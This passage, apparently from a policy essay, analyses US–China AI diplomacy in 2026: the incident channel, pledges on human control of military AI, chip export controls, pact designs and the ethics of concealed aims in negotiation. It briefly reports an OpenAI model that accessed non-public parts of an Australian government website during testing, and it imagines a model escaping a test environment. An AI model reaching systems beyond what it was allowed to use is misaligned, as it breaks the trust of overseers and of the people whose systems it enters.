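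The trade negotiators discussed AI the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry later called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and White House security staff had run the Geneva talks, so the trade dialogue was a separate channel.

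If there was any spillover in September, it may have been from trade policy to AI. Officials who already met regularly about tariffs added AI to their agenda, much as Lindberg expected European committees to do. But by then AI was important enough that the leaders could have raised it without a trade committee.

### Two texts for one agreement

The two governments published separate accounts of the September agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on 25 September, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) followed the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments.

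| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." Most researchers use the term for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under that definition, the American text would not cover many of the systems that can cause accidents today. Both governments probably mean the same technology, so the mismatch may never matter in practice.

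The American and Chinese accounts differ in their wording, which affects how far to trust later reports. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses it. In November Bessent spoke in New York about the new dialogue on "superintelligence", while Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) described it as a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". Either Beijing had agreed to the term but preferred not to use it, or the White House had overstated what Xi accepted.

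The Chinese list also shows how small a part AI played in the summit, as AI comes seventh of eight items. Three days after the list appeared, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### What counts as an incident?

The channel is meant for American and Chinese officials to warn each other quickly when a model from their own country does something dangerous that could affect the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The published texts do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue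 amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what either government should do after one.

It can be hard to decide whether to report an AI incident to China. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models accessed non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American official would have good reason to report this, because an American model entered a foreign government's system without permission, and good reason not to, because it did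 no known harm and had nothing to do with China.

Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between catching every dangerous event and avoiding false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that developers in the two countries record 1,000 strange events a year, five of which could seriously hurt the other country. A low threshold might produce 200 alerts that include all five, but only one alert in 40 would matter, and the people receiving them might stop paying attention. A high threshold might produce only ten alerts, three of which would matter, but two dangerous events would go unreported.

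An alert also reveals information about the country that sends it. If Arden warns Belmar that one of its models has escaped from a test environment, Belmar learns that Arden has a model capable of escaping, and perhaps how it did so. Each government therefore has a reason to report late or say little. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could slow it.

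The channel could also fail in a more dangerous way. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared understanding of how to respond to an alert. One of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American model accidentally shut down a Chinese power station, a prompt call might calm things down, but only if the person in Beijing believed it and was in touch with the armed forces. The Treasury and China's commerce ministry, which handled much of the September work, are not obvious places to find such a person.

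Bessent nevertheless hoped the dialogue would do more than pass on warnings. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be the most useful expansion of cooperation so far, because it would include China in the kind of work that governments had reserved for a smaller group at Bletchley. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list the exchange of testing methods.

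Both texts had promised another exchange by or in November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Two days later, the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, which may have been the promised exchange. If so, what the texts called a dialogue has so far happened mainly at meetings that would have taken place anyway.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent described the new military agreement in slightly different ways in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and then that nobody should launch a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

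These are three different promises. A rule for "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while a rule for launching major operations might cover only the first order of a war. "Involved" is also weaker than the 2024 wording, which gave humans control. A commander who approves 300 targets proposed by an AI system in an hour has 12 seconds for each, so she is involved in every strike but may control very few of them.

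The Chinese account does not settle which version is right. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presented this as Xi's proposal and did not say that Trump had agreed to it or that it applied to weapons. China had already used nearly the same phrase in October 2023, in an initiative on AI governance that dealt mainly with civilian technology. According to the same readout, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

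Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Euronews reported that he had also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is therefore much better documented than the 2026 one. Trump and Xi probably discussed military AI and found nothing to disagree about, but that falls short of a text that officers in both armed forces would have to follow.

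### Chips, export controls and global rules

The talks have left out export controls, the part of AI policy that matters most to Chinese companies. American officials refused to discuss them at Geneva, and neither government's September text mentions chips. When CNBC asked Bessent in May 2026 about sales of the H200, an advanced chip made by the American company Nvidia, he said the Commerce Department made those decisions.

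American policy on chips became stricter while the AI talks continued. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on remote access three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. He also argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. On this view, Chinese models are both a shared risk to discuss with Beijing and a reason to keep chips away from it.

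On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict running certain models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that developers have already published. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The commerce ministry also announced the first AI dialogue.

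The record so far fits capture by rivalry slightly better than encapsulation, because the two governments did not set these limits together. China raised American technology restrictions at Geneva, and the United States would not negotiate over them, so rivalry limited what the talks could cover from the start. However, neither government has had to remove chips from an agreed agenda. The limits also look like encapsulation in one respect, since both governments kept restricting each other's technology without ending the AI talks.

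The two governments also disagree about international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and the United States had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. China wants more international rules and has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization to promote its approach.

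Kratsios was in effect ruling out spillover in advance. A functionalist would hope that officials who started by exchanging warnings would eventually need common definitions, then inspectors, and then people to supervise them. Kratsios described roughly this process as something to prevent. Hoffmann had predicted that governments would watch for this kind of gradual loss of sovereignty, but only after they had given some up, and Washington has not yet given up any.

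### Experts and researchers

Scientists and former officials discussed these subjects long before the leaders did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, led the dialogue and wrote publicly in 2020 about limits on military AI.

A more technical series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in England in October 2023 with researchers including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI developers. For example, they said that no system should be able to help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

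These meetings work much as Pugwash did. Participants can discuss a proposal without committing their governments, and some of the Chinese scientists advise officials at home. The Lima statement came after five years of expert discussion of military AI, so the experts may have helped bring it about. But nobody has produced evidence as good as Evangelista's on the Soviet scientists, whom he traced from a meeting abroad to a conversation with Gorbachev. The experts may also have chosen the nuclear question because they knew both governments already held similar views.

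Experts are now considering how to make the official dialogue work. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion of this question in October. Kyle Chan suggested limited technical exchanges, which the official dialogue can test with little effort.

AI research cooperation between the United States and China grew in the 2010s. This supports the first half of some people's claim that research cooperation grew while official policy cooperation stalled. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with authors in both countries had roughly quadrupled since 2010, and was far higher than for any other pair of countries. But the number rose by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest growth in the period.

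Joint research appears to have levelled off more recently. *Wired* counted papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 134 with authors at institutions in both countries in 2024 and 141 in 2025. The total number of papers rose from 4,497 to 5,290, so the joint share fell from about 3.0% to 2.7%. One conference is a small sample, and counts of AI papers in general are weak evidence about joint work on safety.

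The pattern began to reverse in 2026, when Trump and Xi restarted official talks and the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon extended their bans on work with Chinese institutions. Research cooperation had not kept policy cooperation going when Biden left office, and better relations between the leaders did not stop the agencies from restricting researchers. So far the two kinds of cooperation have moved almost independently, although functionalists would expect each to support the other.

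### Did the nuclear statement lead to the military one?

Between Lima and Shenzhen, agreement seems to have spread from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. One plausible reason is that human control over nuclear weapons is less useful if an AI system can start the crisis. Suppose both countries keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons but let AI systems order conventional missile strikes. An AI system could then destroy a command centre that also handles nuclear forces, and a frightened leader might respond with a nuclear weapon. Officials who took the 2024 statement seriously would therefore have good reason to extend it.

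There is no public sign that anyone used this argument to get the later agreement. Bessent presented the agreement as one of Trump's achievements, not as an extension of Biden's work. A different administration had taken over in Washington, and the Treasury secretary does not normally deal with nuclear command.

The two governments also held similar positions before either agreement. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Chinese position paper from December 2021 said that people must remain responsible for AI weapons. Two leaders who wanted something to announce could have found this overlap quickly.

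In February 2026, both governments also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain, though about 35 other countries signed it. Cooperation therefore does not seem to have widened steadily since the Lima statement. The two governments seem willing to endorse human involvement in general terms at a summit of their own, but reluctant to accept anything more detailed.

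For now, existing agreement and a year of friendly summits explain the November pledge at least as well as spillover does.

### The military communications memorandum

The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum and the AI channel are both meant to stop misunderstandings from turning into fighting, but this shared purpose does not by itself show that they are parts of one widening process.

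A general thaw in relations more likely explains both the memorandum and the AI channel. Xinhua listed the memorandum separately from the AI channel, alongside continued cooperation in the search for the remains of missing American servicemen. CBS News reported that the two sides had agreed to "accelerate" work on military communications, which implies that this work began before the AI channel existed. Different officials were responsible for each. The same summit also made progress on tariffs and drugs, as one would expect in a thaw.

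The two channels could still become connected. If an AI system caused an accident that one military took for an attack, a warning through the AI channel would help little unless it reached the officers deciding how to respond. The governments would then have a practical reason to link the channels or write common procedures for both. A link made because a drill or a real alert had gone wrong would be the clearest example of functional spillover in the record.

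### Counting what has changed

We can score the record on the three kinds of widening. We count a subject if the leaders or their governments agreed to discuss it or stated a common position on it, which is a generous test.

| Step | Subjects added | New joint authority | Change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | None | None |
| Geneva, May 2024 | None, though direct talks began | None | None |
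| Lima, November 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | None | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | None, though talks were to resume | None | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Warnings about AI incidents | None | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Major military operations, by Bessent's account | None | None |

Cooperation has widened somewhat, to four subjects in three years. Schmitter would have called this spill-around, because the number of subjects grew while the two governments gained no joint authority. But he was thinking of agencies that already provided a service. When governments agree to discuss incidents, they have not yet exchanged any warnings, so counting subjects makes the cooperation look more advanced than it is.

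The row for May 2026 also shows a weakness that can't be seen in the totals. Biden and Xi's talks had produced no office or regular meeting that could continue without them, so Trump's officials had to begin again. European committees kept meeting when governments changed, which is largely why neofunctionalists expected their work to accumulate. An incident channel with permanent staff might provide the same continuity for AI, and that may be the channel's most important feature if the governments ever build it.

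The "none" for values in every row applies only to the agreements; American policy did change. In 2024 the United States sponsored a UN resolution on safe AI, but in 2026 it was asking other governments to keep the G20 out of the subject. The two governments are now further apart on international AI rules than they were at Bletchley, mainly because US policy changed.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The future of the tariff truce also appears to depend on that meeting.

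### Russia

The United States and Russia have announced no comparable AI dialogue. Russia did not sign the Bletchley Declaration or join the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists UN reform, energy, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks as subjects of their joint declaration, but not AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration's decisions. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) pointed out that the line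 about nuclear war repeats one Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on 41 years earlier. If the nuclear dialogue begins, human control of nuclear weapons would be easy to add, because two of the three governments have already accepted it.

The declaration's passage on the International Criminal Court comes closer to a shared political principle than anything in the AI agreements. The Korea Times reported that all three leaders promised to respect the immunity of government officials before such courts. The court has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since 2023. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Reuters that this "pushback against international norms and courts" was the declaration's most interesting feature. The United States has opposed the court's power over its own officials for more than twenty years, so the promise does not show that Moscow or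 Beijing changed American values. But the principle the three leaders found easiest to agree on protects officials from international courts, which counts against the hope that summits with authoritarian leaders will spread liberal principles.

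## Should an AI risk pact be sealed off from other disputes or built to widen?

Trump and Xi agreed on the AI incident channel at a summit that dealt mostly with other business. They also extended their trade truce by two months, and China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Neither government described the channel as depending on the coal. But the White House could suspend the channel if the coal never arrives, and Beijing could suspend it over a dispute about chips. A pact's designers can try to keep it separate from such disputes, or they can link the subjects on purpose.

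### Two kinds of link

Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, examines why negotiators link separate issues. They use tactical linkage to gain bargaining advantage, and substantive linkage because they have come to believe that they cannot deal with one problem without dealing with the other. Betts (2006), in *Conceptualising Interconnections in Global Governance*, explains that substantive links rest on what Haas called consensual knowledge, or "generally accepted understandings about cause-and-effect linkages".

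Suppose Washington offers to license more Nvidia chips if Beijing reports its AI accidents. This link is tactical, because the chips wouldn't make the reports more accurate, and a concession on soybeans might work just as well. Now suppose the two governments agree to limit how much computing power developers may use to train a model. This link is substantive, because each government would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has. A negotiator can tell the two kinds of link apart by asking whether the link would still make sense if neither country wanted anything from the other in trade.

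Some tactical links suit both governments. Arthur Stein, in *The Politics of Linkage* (1980), distinguished these from links that one government imposes through coercion or threats.

Haas thought negotiators could also link subjects too early. His example was the Law of the Sea talks of the 1970s, which covered fishing, shipping, seabed mining and much else. He called this "'premature' issue-packaging", because the subjects had little in common except that they all concerned the ocean. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this judgement and calls it plainly wrong. The outcome offers some support for both views. The resulting 1982 convention now has about 170 parties, but the United States rejected it, mainly because of the rules on seabed mining. Countries could not opt out of one part, so the objection to mining kept the United States out of the rest.

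AI negotiators could easily make the same mistake. Haas noted that experts usually disagree in the early stages of such talks and tend to fit the facts to their goals. AI researchers still disagree about how likely a system is to escape human control, but few now doubt that models can find flaws in software. Linking AI safety to cybersecurity therefore has better support than most such links.

### A sealed pact

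In a sealed pact, governments commit to one task and promise not to suspend it over any other dispute. The American–Soviet naval agreement worked roughly like this, because officials chose to keep it separate from other disputes and both navies faced the same danger. A sealed pact is the easiest kind to sign because each side commits to little. It should also alarm Beijing least, since outsiders would have few openings to campaign for anything more.

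Castro (2025) recommends something close to this in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*. Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wants American and Chinese researchers to track AI incidents together and run joint "red-team" exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. He does not want shared rules, and argues that none of this work needs "trust or political alignment". That seems right for tracking incidents but optimistic for red-teaming, in which each country would let the other's experts probe its models for weaknesses. His precedent, work between American and Soviet laboratories on securing nuclear material, is also weaker than it looks, because most of that work began after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

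The main weakness of a sealed pact is that nobody can force the governments to keep other disputes out of it. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre near Beijing for nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists. Few interests are more widely shared, yet NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on the subject. Experts from the two countries still meet there, most recently in July 2026, but without their governments' joint programme.

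A sealed pact can also remain in force but become useless. The naval rules of 1972 still make sense because ships collide in much the same way as they did then, but a list of reportable AI incidents written in 2026 may not cover the kinds that occur in 2028.

### A pact with review clauses

Review clauses deal with that problem by setting dates on which the parties consider new subjects or stronger powers, without committing them to accept any. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best example. At first its members agreed only to halve their use of the main chemicals, but they also agreed to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science. As evidence of the damage grew, they moved to a full phase-out and added dozens of other chemicals.

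This was substantive linkage of the kind Haas had in mind, and it included China. But shared knowledge was not enough to bring China in. It joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help poorer ones pay for the switch to substitutes. The chemicals also mattered much less to national power than AI does. Although members expanded the protocol's scope and authority, nothing suggests that it changed how China is governed.

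Some AI agreements may be impossible to keep unchanged. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in building the most advanced AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frontier where development stopped, and its rival has less time to respond. Both countries then need closer monitoring, and the pause stops being worthwhile once the monitoring costs either country more than it gains. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also do matching safety research and can verify it, the limit moves to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8. These figures depend on the assumptions of one example, but they suggest that a pause needs its first review within about a year, a deadline that an exchange of accident reports doesn't have.

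*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the most ambitious plan for widening a pact. It starts with secure communication between senior American and Chinese officials and research on verification. Negotiators would then work towards a ban on training AI above a set limit, with monitoring of how companies make and use chips, and could adapt the treaty as technology or politics changed. A government that rejects the last stage, for example because it shares Kratsios's objection to global governance, has a reason to refuse the first, even if a telephone line is harmless in itself.

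Reviews also give opponents a date around which to campaign against the pact, as happened before the US–China science agreement lapsed in 2024. A better clause would keep the existing pact in force if a review ends without agreement.

### A package with trade or chips

Two deals that would each fail alone can succeed as a package. Suppose joint testing of AI models is worth 5 to the United States and −1 to China, which worries about giving away secrets. More chip licences are worth 4 to China and −2 to the United States. China would refuse the testing deal alone and the United States would refuse the licences deal alone, but if they sign both, each gains 3.

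There is good evidence that linking issues can work in trade. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Both opened their farm markets more when an institution tied farm trade to industrial trade. Davis argues that linkage gives more domestic groups a stake in a deal, which helps overcome the groups that oppose it. In the same way, Nvidia might lobby for an AI pact that reopened its Chinese market. But Davis also found that institutions helped make such links credible, and the United States and China have no institution that covers both chips and AI safety. The talks Davis studied were also between allies.

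A quarrel over one part of a wider pact could destroy the other parts. If Congress blocked the chips in the example above, China would be back at −1 and would have reason to stop the testing. Or suppose a pact joins safety, tariffs and chips, and each part alone would have an 80% chance of lasting five years. If the parts fail independently and any failure ends the whole pact, the safety part's chance of lasting falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

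Linkage could also make each part last longer, since a government that breaks one loses them all. Each part would need about a 93% chance of lasting to bring the whole package back to 80%. That seems unlikely for chips, because American policy on them has changed several times since 2022.

### What could rivals safely share?

Under either design, the two governments have to decide what work to do together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared four areas of research by asking whether working together would push forward the most advanced AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm.

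| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | A hidden flaw that lets a rival fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bending the process to suit themselves | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared cluster of computers for safety research | Tampering, or use of the computers to build dangerous systems | Harder |
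| Evaluation | Joint tests of what a model can do | Teaching a rival how to get more out of its own models | Harder |

Verification is a relatively safe area for cooperation because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much detail the cameras could record. Evaluation is riskier because testers try to find the most a model can do. Testers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers can use the same technique to make a better product.

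The ranking is a judgement about risk, not a measurement, and it does not show how much each area would help or how widely the risk varies within each one. Testing whether a model produces biased text reveals little, while designing a tamper-proof chip for verification could require detailed knowledge of a rival's hardware. The ranking is still useful for judging the 2026 talks. The incident channel belongs with protocols in the easier group, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent hopes for belongs in the harder one.

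### The locks on nuclear weapons

People who think governments can share safety technology without sharing power often point to permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. *Keep your enemies safer* (Bucknall and colleagues), citing Ding (2024), explains that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons. A lock made a Soviet bomb less likely to start a war by accident without making it more powerful.

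RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts the example but warns that AI is different. Much of the technology that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to avoid harm, to be more useful or to repeat Communist Party doctrine. A test that measures whether a model can attack computer networks can also help someone train a model to attack them. Even a safety feature that is harmless in itself may encourage its owner to take more risks. American officials refused to give the locks to Pakistan partly because they feared it would then keep its weapons closer to readiness.

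RAND therefore prefers subjects such as incident reporting and risk management. It notes that China has practical experience to offer, since its three main AI regulations all require some incident reporting. RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues on protocols, but they are more willing than RAND to share technical work on verification. I think they are right where the method can be public, because publication lets outsiders look for hidden flaws.

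RAND also argues that early contact makes later cooperation easier. American and Soviet experts already knew one another when the locks became an issue, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. This is a modest form of spillover. But the argument rests on only three cases, and the fear about Pakistan's readiness would have been a reason to refuse to share the locks however well the experts got on.

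### Chinese and American proposals

Chinese and American experts now recommend similar practical measures. As Trump prepared to visit Beijing in May 2026, Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) called for better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of testing, and steps to build confidence on military AI and cyber operations. Castro had proposed incident tracking and joint testing six months earlier, and neither expert proposes trading access to chips for cooperation on safety.

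Xiao and Castro disagree more about the politics. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants Washington to stop treating China only as a rival in AI, and worries that the rivalry will take over AI governance entirely. Castro expects the competition to continue and calls it healthy. Xiao also includes military AI, which Castro leaves out. The similarities may partly reflect limits on what each could publish. Castro was writing in *China Daily*, a state newspaper unlikely to print an American proposal that Beijing disliked, and a scholar at a leading Chinese university has little freedom to criticise official policy.

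Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, offers a longer list, including common methods of assessing models and research on tracing which open models attackers have used. Werbach is more doubtful about cooperation on the most dangerous abilities, because neither government is likely to give up using AI for its own cyberattacks or spying.

Werbach also suggests a less welcome kind of agreement, in which the American and Chinese governments might cooperate to resist international limits on using facial recognition and combining government data. Chinese officials already do both, and American officials have been pushing to do the same. This would come closer to value convergence than anything in the AI safety talks, but it would happen because the United States moved toward China's position for domestic reasons.

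### Shared words and shared values

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. The researchers sorted 430 passages by subject and judged how far the two countries agreed on each. They found strong overlap on making systems reliable and telling users how they work, moderate overlap on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak overlap on privacy and liability for harm.

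For the comparison, researchers read the documents in their original languages and left out international declarations, in which governments tend to say what foreigners want to hear. But the team collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from an executive order by President Biden that Trump later rescinded. Two authors judged the overlap and settled their disagreements by discussion, so another team might have judged it differently.

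Even strong overlap is poor evidence of shared values. The American definition of reliability in the study is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure". A chatbot that never mentions the Tiananmen protests meets that definition if its owner requires it not to. Both countries also worry about AI and dangerous chemicals. Biden's order addressed whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than it would be without AI, whereas a Chinese state think tank listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

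A researcher testing whether the values match would need cases in which safety and political control conflict. For example, a company might discover that its model is very good at organising protests. An American regulator and a Chinese one could both call this "dangerous persuasion" and still disagree about whether it endangered the public or the government. A pact on chemical weapons can work without settling that question, because both governments want to stop the same attack. Shared vocabulary helps them write such a pact and is enough for a modus vivendi.

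### Can anyone seal off AI?

A sealed pact may be impossible if the parts of AI are too closely connected, and the technical evidence that they are is fairly strong. Tests of a model's hacking ability are useful for cyber operations. Bucknall and colleagues point out that researchers need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate how much damage an AI attack could do to it. Checking compliance with limits on training means counting chips. Armed forces can also use many of the same models as everyone else.

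But technical connections do not always force governments to negotiate about everything at once. The American and Soviet navies agreed on how to avoid collisions without limiting their weapons or spying. Whether such connections widen the negotiations depends on how much a particular task reveals or requires. According to Ruggie and colleagues, Haas similarly thought that the success of international bodies depended partly on whether governments could separate the task from national power and status.

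By that standard, governments can seal off some AI work. A warning can describe what a runaway model is doing and how to block it without explaining how anyone built it. A joint test of hacking ability is much harder to seal off, because the method is valuable. A limit on training cannot be sealed off, because it has to cover chips.

The most sensible pact would therefore exclude tactical links but allow substantive ones. The parties could agree to add a subject only if they can show that the pact's existing task fails without it. A link to the military crisis line would probably qualify, because some AI warnings would need to reach military officers. Tariffs would not qualify, and chips would qualify only if the pact limited training.

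Governments could still argue over such a clause, because they can present a tactical link as a substantive one. Beijing could say that Chinese developers need better chips to test their models properly. Bessent's view of the American lead implies that the export controls are themselves a safety measure.

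## Is it honest to sign a narrow pact in the hope of changing the other side?

A government may want an AI safety pact partly because it expects contact to make the other side's politics more like its own. American officials with this motive have a reason to keep quiet about it, since saying so could drive Beijing away. Whether their silence would be dishonest depends on what they intend and whom they mislead.

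### Four attitudes to convergence

Suppose Arden, the invented democracy, offers to exchange reports with Belmar, a one-party state, on AI failures at ports. Arden's chief negotiator thinks the exchange might change Belmar's politics, and she could take any of four attitudes to that possibility.

She may simply *foresee* that the pact could change Belmar, since engineers who file honest reports abroad may come to expect honesty at home, but that is not why she is signing. She may *hope* for this change, though she would sign the same text without that hope. She may *design* the pact to cause it, for instance by requiring month-long workshops where Belmar's engineers would meet Arden's journalists. Or she may *conceal* the design by telling Belmar that the workshops are only for training in fault reports.

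One can test whether each clause of the pact was designed to change Belmar, or whether Arden merely hopes it will, by asking whether Arden would still want the clause if it knew that Belmar would never change. Arden would still want the exchange of reports, but probably not the month with the journalists.

### What counts as deception?

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive people is to intentionally make them believe something false while knowing or believing that it is false. The deceiver does not have to say anything untrue. When President Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", the present tense may have made the sentence true, but it was deceptive if he meant people to conclude that there had never been one. Deception also has to succeed, so someone whose story nobody believes has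 only tried to deceive.

By this definition, merely foreseeing or hoping that the pact will change Belmar deceives nobody, because a private thought does not give anyone else a false belief. Openly designing the pact to bring about that change is also honest, since Belmar can read the clause and refuse it. Concealing the design deceives Belmar if Belmar believes the cover story. Even a true statement, such as "the workshops will cover fault reports", would be deceptive if the negotiator said it to make Belmar think the workshops had no other purpose.

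Silence is harder to judge. Some philosophers define deception broadly enough to include letting people keep a false belief or preventing them from learning a true one. Critics object that ignorance differs from error, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga. If Belmar has never considered what Arden hopes for, Arden's silence leaves it ignorant. But if Arden knows that Belmar is signing only because it wrongly believes Arden has no political aim, Arden is relying on Belmar's mistake. A government therefore need not volunteer its hopes, but it should not deny them or take advantage of a false belief about them.

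### Who would be deceived?

The Chinese government may be the hardest of the possible victims to deceive. In 2013 the Communist Party's General Office told officials to expect Western governments to seek political change, so a hidden plan to bring about that change might not fool anyone in the security ministry.

Chinese engineers would be easier to mislead than their government and would have more to lose. An engineer might attend a workshop thinking it was about model failures, while her hosts were judging whether she could become a reformer. If security officials found out, she could be punished for a purpose she knew nothing about. Unlike her government, which can leave the pact, she cannot undo having attended. Exposing her to this risk without her knowledge is probably the most serious wrong that concealment could involve, and it would be wrong whether or not one-party rule deserves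 protection.

A pact may keep other citizens ignorant. If Arden promises to keep Belmar's reports confidential, Belmar's dockworkers may never hear about a failure that endangered them. Under the narrower definition, Arden has not deceived them, but it would deceive them if it publicly backed a false story that the port had closed for maintenance.

Officials can also deceive their own public. They might tell Congress that a pact is purely technical when they designed it to change China, or promise that it will change China when they don't believe it will. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception also covers speakers who have no belief either way. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. An official who has no idea whether AI talks will open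 up Chinese politics, but assures senators that they will, is in Michael's position. If American officials exaggerated what trade would do to China to win votes in 2000, they came close to this.

Officials can also deceive people they aren't addressing. Beijing and Congress each follow what American officials tell the other, so an official who describes the pact differently to each will probably mislead at least one of them.

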